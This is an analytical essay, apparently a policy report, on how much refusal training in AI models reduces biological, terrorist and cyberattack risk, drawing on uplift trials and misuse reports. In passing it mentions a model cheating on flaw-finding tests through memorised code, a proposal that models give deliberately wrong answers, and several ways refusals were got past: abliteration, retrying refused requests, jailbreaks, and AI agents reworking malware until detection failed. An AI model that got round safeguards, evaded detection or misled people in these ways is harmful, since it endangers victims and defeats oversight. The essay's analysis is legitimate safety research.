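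### Would terrorists use a stripped model?

Terrorist groups usually choose methods that are cheap and proven. CSIS reports that guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80% of attacks in the last decade. A failed experiment can expose a group's members or kill them, so groups have little reason to try new methods. On this view, few attackers will bother with models stripped of their refusal training, and predictions of AI-driven terrorism rest more on worst-case reasoning than on observed behaviour.

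Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism accepts nearly all of this but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that a model stripped of its safeguards and run on a private computer is itself cheap, simple to use and hard to detect, which makes it close to an ideal tool for a terrorist by the sceptics' own criteria.

Hadley is right that the criteria don't rule it out. A group that is cautious about untested bombs may still adopt new software, and the Islamic State used social media more effectively than most governments. Breaking Defense reports that the Islamic State has circulated a guide to AI tools and their risks and trains people in person. But a model has to be reliable to be attractive, because a mistake about explosives can kill the person who relies on it. Models stripped of refusal training that run on an ordinary laptop are smaller and make more mistakes than the leading hosted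 models, and the largest open-weight models need hardware that few small groups own.

The known cases mostly fit the sceptics' account for now. The attackers whom CSIS and Brobst named used ChatGPT, the most familiar tool available. In Anthropic's report, the clearest example of someone running a private model alongside Claude is a Chinese defence researcher with links to military institutions, who was building targeting software for electronic warfare. Attackers who use whatever is at hand are the most likely to meet a refusal, so training mainstream assistants to refuse is more valuable against conventional violence than the supply of models with their refusals removed would suggest.

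The same preference for simple methods limits what those refusals achieve. An attacker who can't get help with a bomb can use a knife or a vehicle without a chatbot's help. When attackers switch, refusals reduce deaths only if the simpler method kills fewer people. It often does, but in Nice in 2016 a man driving a lorry killed 86 people.

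## Estimating the effect on biological weapons risk

Refusal training can lower the risk of a biological attack only if the model would otherwise have made an attack more likely to succeed and the refusal keeps that help from someone who would have used it. In the estimate, u (the uplift) covers the first condition, and r and s cover the second. It makes sense to start with u, because refusals can't lower the risk if the model provides no uplift.

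### What models add in a laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Nobody knew whether a beginner could use that knowledge to do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested this with 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience.

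A random 77 of them could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks, with no teaching apart from training in safety and in using AI models. The tasks resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. To complete the core sequence of tasks, a participant had to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce the virus.

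| | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| What the researchers had planned for | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| What experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The models made no detectable difference to the main result, and both groups did far worse than expected. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, explains that one or two lucky participants can change the result. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

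The trial's 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with models to the rate with the internet alone runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate with the internet alone is 6.6%, the models could have lowered it by five percentage points or raised it by almost eleven. GovAI assumed a rise of ten points in its bioterrorism scenario. The trial suggests that a rise of that size is unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

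Some of the smaller results favoured the models. People with a model finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned before the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that people were about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task with a model, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If that ratio held for each of three tasks in a row, the chance of completing all three would almost triple. But the same analysis gives a ratio of only 1.32 for the core sequence, so the gains don't seem to multiply like that.

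The usual explanation for the weak result is tacit knowledge, the manual skill and judgement that people gain by doing laboratory work. This fits with both groups rating YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, since a video can show how to handle a flask. But the models also frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's summary of an analysis of the participants' conversations by RAND, a research organisation, and SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

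The cause of the failure matters a great deal for predicting u. A more accurate model won't improve a beginner's manual skill, but it will stop ordering the wrong DNA fragments. If bad advice caused much of the failure, uplift in the laboratory could rise quickly as models improve.

The trial ran in mid-2025, and there seems to be no published laboratory trial of 2026 models. Anthropic reports that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, tested well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but says it can no longer give that assurance for its current models.

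The trial also measures uplift, not the effect of refusals, because the models ran without safety classifiers and the tasks were ordinary laboratory work that a model has little reason to decline. This suits the estimate, since u is meant to describe someone who gets the model's help freely.

### Larger gains on a computer

Novices gain much more on tasks they can do at a desk. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 times is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two accuracies is closer to 3.5. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with models scored 28%, compared with 22% for expert virologists without them. The models usually did better on their own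 than when novices used them.

On one of the eight problem sets, novices without models scored 58% and those with models scored 53%, a difference small enough to be chance. The set asked for a long virology design, and the researchers gave everyone the published paper that described the underlying method. A likely reason for the result is that finding the right paper was most of what a model could have contributed. The comparison has flaws, because some models refused and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions. Still, it suggests that uplift is smaller for people who already know where to find the relevant research.

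These participants also used mid-2025 models, so the difference from the laboratory trial comes mostly from the type of task. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews the wider evidence and also concludes that current uplift is mainly digital. It notes that earlier studies by OpenAI and RAND found no statistically significant gain over the internet, even for written plans. It also cites a more recent analysis, which argues that people overstate the hands-on barrier and found that current models can accurately guide a user through making a virus.

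Physical work matters because an attack needs many steps to go right. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, points out that seven steps with a 50% chance each give less than a 1% chance overall. He argues that a model's help with a few of them leaves the odds extremely low. The odds would stay low, but the estimate depends on how much they change. If a model raised two of the seven steps from 50% to 90%, the overall chance would go from 0.8% to 2.5%. This increase of 1.7 percentage points is seventeen times the u of 0.001 in the worked example.

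Olvera's conclusion holds up better if one step is nearly impossible. If an attacker has a one in 10,000 chance of getting the materials, the same help with two other steps adds less than four in a million to the chance of success. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, so their trial can't show how often beginners would fail at that step.

### What an attacker could get from gpt-oss

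Developers releasing open-weight models had usually estimated the danger by measuring how often the model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that this tests the wrong model, since a determined attacker will modify it first. Before their employer, OpenAI, released gpt-oss in August 2025, they tried to estimate the most help a capable attacker could get from it in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed the attacker had expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but not enough to build a comparable model from scratch.

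To test what an attacker could do, OpenAI's researchers altered the larger gpt-oss model themselves. They removed the refusals from one version, and they also trained another on biology problems and on using a web browser. Removing the refusals left the model's general abilities intact. On a set of open questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the version with the extra biology training beat the experts' score of about 20%. For those questions, r was close to 1 for people using the released model and close to zero for anyone with an altered copy.

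OpenAI then compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, its leading reasoning model that spring. It had judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help with creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests, and beat it by one point on the other. On four tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528. It was clearly better than the other open models at spotting errors in laboratory procedures, but on most tests at least one of them already matched or came close to it.

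Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to what people could do with open models in biology but wouldn't substantially advance it. This contributed to the company's decision to publish the weights. They didn't alter the other open models in the same way, so they probably underrated those models and overstated how much gpt-oss added. But they acknowledge that their own attack may have fallen short of the worst case, because their training data was limited and most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work.

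They also warn that a series of releases could raise the total risk to a high level even if each one adds little. This is a familiar objection to judging releases by marginal risk, and it is notable because they had just used marginal risk to support a release.

Most of the gain in biology came from removing the refusals and adding the browser, both of which attackers can do for far less than a million dollars. SecureBio's four tests were also among the eight problem sets in Zhang and colleagues' study, where o3 was one of the models that helped the novices. So by late summer 2025, people with suitable hardware could download a model that, once altered, roughly matched o3 on those tests. A hosted model's refusals could keep little of that digital help from someone who knew this.

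Open models have improved since, though it is hard to say by how much in biology. GLM-5.2 answered CAISI's sensitive biology questions more readily than the American models did, but no developer seems to have published a worst-case study like OpenAI's for GLM-5.2 or competing models. If open models trail closed ones by less than a year, as the 2025 safety report estimated, the best of them should have overtaken o3, released in April 2025, by spring 2026.

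Anthropic says one reason for the pace is that seven Chinese laboratories have secretly used Claude's answers to train their own models. It attributes more than three million exchanges with Claude in ten days in June to Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2. In experiments, Anthropic found that a model trained on a stronger model's answers can gain dangerous biological abilities even when the answers contain little biology. It adds that Claude's safeguards don't transfer to the new model.

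That is less hopeful than refusals spreading through training on a safer model's output, but both can happen. Conversations about coding and reasoning contain few refusals to learn from, whereas a dataset of safe responses consists largely of refusals. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this complaint, and outsiders can't check its figures. But if the complaint is right, abilities can spread between developers faster than refusals do.

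### Scientists whose intent is unclear

The people in these trials were volunteers doing harmless tasks. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases of real people using its models in ways it thought could support the development of biological weapons. All the users were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them meant harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, which protects them but prevents anyone else from checking its judgement.

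The most worrying case, apart from the platform that sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse, involved bird flu. A researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how the virus adapts to mammals. The virus has killed roughly half the people with confirmed infections but doesn't yet spread efficiently between people, so such research could help scientists recognise a coming pandemic or help someone cause one. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this work on its stronger models, and the researcher carried on with two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these mostly helped with data analysis and study design, and gave the researcher much less help than a stronger model would have.

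In the third case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5, a far stronger model, write a complete grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. It took about an hour. The classifiers didn't intervene because the application proposed to weaken a virus, but knowing what weakens it could also help someone preserve or strengthen it. The last two cases concerned toxins, which the researchers were mostly studying as possible medicines. One researcher told Claude to keep its descriptions of the toxin and of a viral protein vague in progress reports to the state programme that funded the work.

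Readers could easily overestimate how common this is. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it regards as adversarial and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and only some had notable potential for misuse, though the company doesn't say how many.

Refusal training handles users like these badly because it mostly teaches a model to react to what a request reveals. A virologist developing a vaccine can send the same request as one developing a weapon. A model that refuses when the user mentions killing people will answer both, since the weapon designer has every reason not to mention it. Anthropic argues that open malice is often a sign that someone isn't very sophisticated.

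A user may not know that their work is helping to develop weapons. The Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. If one of those scientists had honestly answered a chatbot's questions about the work, the answers would have sounded innocent.

A developer could train its model to refuse whole subjects and ignore stated intent, but this would also block legitimate researchers. In the worked example, where each refusal costs a legitimate user $5, the rule breaks even if it refuses one mass-casualty attacker for every 4 million legitimate users. A scientist who loses a day's work might lose $500, and at that cost the rule must refuse one attacker for every 40,000 legitimate users to break even. Such broad refusals may still be worthwhile for a few extremely dangerous procedures, but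 they are hard to justify for the general study of toxins, which has produced useful drugs.

Anthropic designed its classifiers to stop novices from recreating known weapons while leaving most of that general work alone. For more advanced biology, the company concludes that the only safe approach is to limit access to users whose identity and institution it can verify. The bird flu researcher's move to weaker models also depended on classifiers that Anthropic runs itself. If the strongest model available had been downloadable, the researcher could have used it for everything.

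### Whether refusals reach anyone dangerous

Most of the evidence so far supports the view that refusal training matters little for biological weapons. The people with the skill to build a weapon are trained scientists, whose requests look like ordinary research. States and organised groups can run their own models. Chan and colleagues note that insiders, such as laboratory staff, can already get past checks on identity and authorisation. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of novices with access to models gave no indication of difficulty getting round the safeguards.

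The last figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. The novices were answering test questions, many of which a model has no reason to refuse, and some novices had experience writing prompts or probing models for weaknesses. "No indication of difficulty" could mean that they got past the safeguards or never encountered any. Either way, the safeguards didn't stop those novices from getting help, and the novices didn't have to pretend to be anyone else.

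The case for refusals rests on less skilled attackers. Successful biological attacks are extremely rare, partly because people with the motive rarely have the expertise and resources, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* In an essay quoted there, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that AI will give intelligence to "malicious (but otherwise average) people". If he is right, the new danger comes from people without training, who are more likely to say openly what they want, to know no other source of help, and to give up when a model refuses them.

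These two positions are compatible because they describe different attackers. They differ on how much a model helps untrained people. People who quit after one refusal would probably have quit at a later obstacle anyway, such as laboratory work. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 25 of the 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions even though the researchers paid them. Judging by the evidence from mid-2025 models, refusals stop the people least likely to succeed, so they reduce the risk very little.

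That could change if models get good enough to help a beginner overcome the later obstacles. Suppose u for mass-casualty attempts rises from 0.001 to 0.01 and the worked example's other numbers stay the same. The harm prevented each year then rises from $60 million to $600 million. But if equally capable open-weight models appear and s falls from 0.02 to 0.0005, the harm prevented is only $15 million, less than before the models improved. Refusals prevent the most harm while the best hosted models can help a beginner and no downloadable model can. Spreading refusal training to developers who release weights does little to lengthen that period, because anyone can remove the refusals from a copy.

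Refusal training still gives some protection against the least capable attackers, who may not know that altered copies exist or may be unable to run a large one. Chan and colleagues expect people with some university biology to gain more from a model than novices, because they can ask precise questions and recognise a bad answer. Most people with that background could presumably also find and run an altered model.

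Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers would deter attackers better than refusals, because an attacker who is refused knows to try elsewhere. The laboratory trial gives this idea some support, since the models' unintended mistakes led participants to pursue approaches that failed. But a model that deliberately misled people who asked about viruses would also mislead students and vaccine researchers, and nobody could trust its answers on the subject.

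### Evidence that would settle it

The most direct test would be a laboratory trial with three groups of novices. One would have only the internet, one an assistant that refuses part of the work, and one the same assistant without refusals. Because the tasks would be harmless, the researchers would have to program the refusals. The second group would be free to reword requests or look for help elsewhere, including from other models. The difference in success between the second and third groups would estimate how much refusals hinder novices who have those options.

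At the success rates Hong and colleagues saw, such a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Their groups were a quarter of that size. Researchers could use fewer people if they measured progress on single tasks, where success is more common, but those results would be weaker evidence about a whole attack. Repeating the trial with biology graduates would show whether they gain more, as Chan and colleagues expect.

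Funding for this work may be less of a problem than it was. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies sell the models the lab would test, so it would need the freedom to publish results they dislike.

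A trial can't recruit terrorists, however, and paid volunteers have different reasons to persist. AI companies could supply some of the missing evidence by publishing how many users stop after a model refuses a biology request, how many reword it, and how many move to a weaker model, as the bird flu researcher did. If nearly everyone who openly asks for a weapon stops after one refusal and never returns, that would fit the view that refusals deter unskilled people, though some of them will have gone to another company. It would count heavily against that view if most came back within the hour with a cover story.

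Historical cases could also help, because investigators know a good deal about the few people who have tried to make biological weapons, including their training, how long they kept going and what stopped them. If several were untrained and gave up for lack of information, a refusal might have stopped people like them. If most had the information but failed to grow or spread the agent, a model's help or refusal would have made little difference.

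## Estimating the effect on serious cyberattacks

Estimates for cyberattacks can draw on many more real cases than estimates for biological attacks, because cyberattacks happen every day and leave evidence. Stolen records turn up for sale, the attacker's code often stays on the victim's machines, and an AI company may have the whole conversation on file if the attacker used its model.

Attackers also benefit from quick feedback. A beginner growing cells may not find out for days that something went wrong, but a failed program usually produces an error at once, and a model can read the error and try again. The manual skill that novices lacked in the laboratory trial hardly matters in cyberattacks. Attackers can also hand much of the work to an agent, a model connected to software that lets it run commands, see the results and decide what to do next. So the uplift, u, is probably larger in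 cyber than in biology.

Refusals are also harder to get right, because attackers and defenders need the same skills. Companies pay testers to break into their networks, and someone has to find a flaw before anyone can repair or exploit it. Most individual steps in an attack look harmless too. Logging in to a server and listing its files is ordinary work for an administrator, so a model that judges one step at a time has little evidence of whether it is helping an attacker.

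A long attack gives the model many chances to refuse, but the attacker can ask again. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and the model has an independent 5% chance of refusing each one. About 81% of attacks then meet at least one refusal. If the attacker's software repeats each refused request once, only about 8% of attacks reach a step that the model refuses twice. Real refusals aren't independent, so persistence won't work quite this well. But it worked when the UK AI Security Institute tested open-weight models in July 2026. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task and that a small number of repeat attempts got past the refusals.

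### What a refused attacker could use instead

The same tests show which models an attacker could switch to after being refused. AISI gave each model 70 separate cyber tasks, the easiest suited to a technical person with little security training and the hardest to someone with ten years' experience. It also had the models attack simulated company networks from start to finish. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the separate tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On the simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

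Two later estimates cover GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, calls GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of cyber tests that the research organisation Epoch AI maintains.

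| Open-weight model | Basis of the comparison | Months behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models released January–September 2025 | Internal tests | 6–10 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Separate tasks | 4 | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Separate tasks | 5 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | NIST's estimate | About 4 | The Straits Times |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's index | 6–7 | Barry |

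AISI summarises its results as a lag of four to seven months. That slightly understates the lag of DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse in the main simulated network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that wasn't the strongest of its time. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. But they resemble a real intrusion more than separate tasks do, so the longer lag they suggest may be more relevant to serious attacks.

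*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives a better idea of how much help an attacker loses by switching than a lag in months does. UK AISI and CAISI had Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models, which the testers ran with system-level safeguards switched off. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven.

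These results allow a rough estimate of s, which is 1 − u′/u when the substitute is merely worse. Measured by progress through the network, Kimi K3 provides about 60% as much help as the best models, so s is about 0.4. Measured by complete attacks, it provides about 15% as much, so s is about 0.85. The second estimate is especially uncertain because it relies on one success in ten attempts, and the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Both estimates also assume that the attacker would make no progress without a model and that every strong closed model refuses.

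Even the lower figure is far above the 0.02 in the worked example for mass-casualty attackers. So in July 2026, an attacker who needed the strongest model for a difficult target and couldn't get it was much worse off.

This advantage shrinks quickly. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests, while Claude Mythos Preview produced 56. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview in April because of its cyber abilities. Measured against Mythos Preview alone, s would be about 0.11. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has reason to stress the danger of open models, but its result fits NIST's estimate of a four-month lag.

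By August, however, Anthropic had a stronger model, Mythos 5. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's own figures, which nobody has independently verified. In those figures, GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Mythos 5 at finding flaws, but it scored 54.4% at turning flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5.

Some of GLM-5.3's apparent skill at finding software flaws may come from memory. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular, in which the model had to find flaws planted in open-source code. Code that the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. The model would presumably do worse on private software it had never seen. Irregular has found the same problem in closed models, so it may distort comparisons between GLM-5.3 and those models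 less than it distorts the scores themselves.

How much an attacker loses also depends on the target. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which relays reporting by WIRED, describes a test by the evaluation company Vals with two simulated intrusions. A restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of the objectives and an open-weight DeepSeek model 73%. In the harder intrusion, which required moving from one organisation's network into another's, the OpenAI model scored 27 out of 31 and the DeepSeek model 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with the DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model.

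Many criminals don't need to attack hard targets. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that opportunistic attackers still succeed with flaws that are years old, and that the use of previously unknown flaws has not visibly increased. An older open-weight model may be enough for these attackers, which would put s close to zero.

The open-weight models' refusals did little to hinder testers. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits, GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks, and GLM-5.2 had never refused CAISI's exploit tasks. Developers in China have adopted refusal training for openly malicious requests, but it has had little effect on agents that carry out attacks. Even if it were effective, attackers could remove it. Anthropic weakened GLM-5.3's refusals by abliteration and found that the model kept most of its normal abilities, according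 to Kumari. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that within days of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak.

### What attackers did with Claude

The largest published study of actual misuse is *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), written by Anthropic staff. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and compares each account's activity with a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

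About two-thirds of the accounts used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 of them, or 6.5%, used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, which requires the model to adapt to a live target. Those 54 had the highest average risk score of any group. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

Guru and colleagues caution that better detection may explain part of the rise. Their risk score adds up ratings of who the actor appears to be, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. It ranks cases by how much they should worry defenders and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, so it can't substitute for u. The sample contains only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail.

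Technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score, with a correlation of 0.28. In biology, people who give up easily are probably the ones a model would have helped least. But if a model can supply most of the missing skill in a cyberattack, an impatient amateur may gain as much from it as a professional, and a refusal that deters amateurs removes more of the risk than it would in biology. The correlation is weak evidence for this at best, because the score doesn't measure success.

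Two operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report show what Claude can contribute to a cyberattack. The first was a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic's evidence and public reporting link to the group Midnight Blizzard. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly governments, embassies and defence companies in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Claude helped build and run the phishing campaigns, ran commands on victims' systems and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents modified the malware until the product no longer detected it. The human operators mainly set targets and adjusted the workflows.

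A state intelligence service could have done most of this without AI, so the model mainly added speed, which still hurts defenders. Detecting a piece of malware used to force its makers to spend time on a new version, and Anthropic argues that automation now shifts the burden back to the defenders.

The second operation involved criminals whom Anthropic suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One of them broke into a software provider and used that access to steal data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with agents doing nearly all the work. Another used a single stolen login token to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic observes that such operators often don't understand the systems they break into and leave the details to the model. The uplift was probably much larger for them than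 for the Russian group.

### What finally stopped them

Anthropic detected the ShinyHunters accounts, banned them, and contacted governments, industry partners and victims. It also reports disrupting the espionage group and sharing intelligence with the authorities where appropriate. Even if Claude refused some requests, it did enough of the work for both operations to succeed against several victims before Anthropic acted.

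Monitoring catches people whom refusals don't stop, partly because long attacks have many steps. Suppose that each of the 32 steps has a 5% chance of raising an alert, the same chance assumed earlier for a refusal. About 81% of attacks then raise at least one alert. Asking again may get an attacker past a refusal, but it can't erase an alert, and each new request could trigger another.

If a monitor judged each step alone, innocent administrators would trigger alerts about as often as attackers. Telling them apart requires looking at the whole account, including its targets and whether the user owns them. Guru and colleagues found that the most dangerous account in their study, which belonged to a suspected state-sponsored group, used about the same number of techniques as many medium-risk accounts. It stood out because an agent chained the techniques together with little human help. A model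 deciding whether to refuse a single request could easily miss that pattern.

Refusals may still have contributed by slowing attackers down and giving investigators a signal, as the blocked grant application did in biology, but the published cases don't show how often this happened. They provide better evidence for system-level safeguards. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, which have extra protections that block prohibited work. Those protections may have driven attackers to weaker models, but it's also possible that few attackers could get access or that Anthropic missed them.

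Bans come too late to prevent much of the damage. The ShinyHunters affiliates had taken more than a terabyte of data from one technology company before they were banned. Stolen accounts make the delay longer because the activity appears to come from a legitimate customer. The affiliates found one victim's key for using AI models and used it to run further attacks for about three weeks. A political hacker in the same report ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys.

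Limiting access worked better in one case. A Russian-speaking thief who had attacked about 30 AI companies in four days tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, but all of them failed. None of these defences would have kept the thief from a model that anyone can download.

### From serious attacks to catastrophic ones

All of these operations involved theft, spying or extortion. They hurt many people, but none came close to damaging a whole society. The closest case was at an energy company, where the criminals claimed they could remotely control customers' home electric car chargers.

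The best-known example of a far larger attack is NotPetya, malware that Russian military intelligence released in 2017. It targeted Ukraine but spread worldwide and did about $10 billion of damage, according to a former White House adviser. A state that wants to repeat it has its own experts and can run a private model, so refusals would have almost no effect. Refusals would hinder criminals more, but criminals usually want money and have little to gain from a national emergency.

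Ordinary criminals could cause a catastrophe by accident. In 2021 a ransomware attack led the company that runs the largest fuel pipeline in the eastern United States to shut it down, and petrol stations ran dry across several states. An amateur who lets an AI agent loose in systems he doesn't understand could do something similar. If one in 100,000 AI-assisted intrusions led to a $10 billion accident, each intrusion would carry an expected $100,000 of catastrophic damage in addition to the harm the criminal intended. That rate is invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the real one. But refusals could reduce catastrophic risk this way by stopping ordinary criminals, which is much less plausible in biology.

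### Buying time for defenders

Since open-weight models eventually catch up, protections on closed models can only delay attackers. AISI argues that the delay is valuable because defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

The value depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose that a new model reveals many flaws on the day it appears, and that defenders repair the remaining ones at a constant rate, taking six months on average. The share repaired after t months is

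1 − exp(−t/6)

If flaws take six months to repair on average, a ten-month lag between a closed model and an equally capable open one gives defenders time to repair 81% of them. A seven-month lag gives them time to repair 69%, and a four-month lag 49%. Cutting the lag from ten months to four would therefore leave attackers about 2.7 times as many open flaws. The six-month average is invented, and some old equipment never gets repaired. But each new closed model starts another window for repairs, so the benefit recurs for as long as there is a lag.

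Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network that AISI built with stronger defences and no deliberate way in. With their safeguards disabled, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

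AISI lists many reasons for caution. The network had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to the intrusion, some standard Windows defences were off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, said the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model should match it between January and April 2027. AISI warns that earlier lags don't predict whether open models will reproduce the most recent jumps.

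Defenders seem to use at least some of the time they gain. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 13 large American companies through Project Glasswing. According to a post reproduced by Mediafax, a paper compared them with 267 Chinese technology companies, which had no access. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected, or roughly 36 extra per company each month. The gain shrank to about 40% in a comparison with 26 large companies outside China, which are probably more similar to the 13.

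Even 40% is a substantial effect, but the paper counts disclosed flaws, and customers are safer only once they install the fixes. A town council running old software, for example, gets no benefit until its supplier issues an update and someone installs it. Anthropic also chose the companies, and large firms with good security teams are the most likely to use early access.

Sceptics doubt that restricting one model delays attackers for long. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports their argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. AISI observed both models' abilities in the same month. If OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 without safeguards, Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview would have delayed attackers by weeks at most.

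The sceptics' point is a reason to spread safeguards among the few companies with the strongest hosted models, because the safeguards delay attackers only until one of those companies offers equivalent help to anyone who asks. Refusal training is one of these safeguards, though classifiers, monitoring and bans probably contribute more. Spreading refusal training to open-weight developers adds much less, because a copy with the training removed appears after about three days, and three days extends a delay of four to seven months by around 2%.

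### When the refused user is a defender

Refusals can also slow defenders down. Closed models refused to help Hugging Face investigate its break-in in July 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company used GLM-5.2 instead. CAISI rates that model's cyber abilities as similar to those of Opus 4.6, so Hugging Face may have switched to a model only a few months behind, but someone still had to get an unfamiliar model working during an emergency.

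A refusal that both attacker and defender can eventually get past may still hinder the defender more. Someone planning an intrusion can spend a week choosing and testing a model that won't refuse, but the victim often learns of the intrusion while it is happening and has no time to look for another model.

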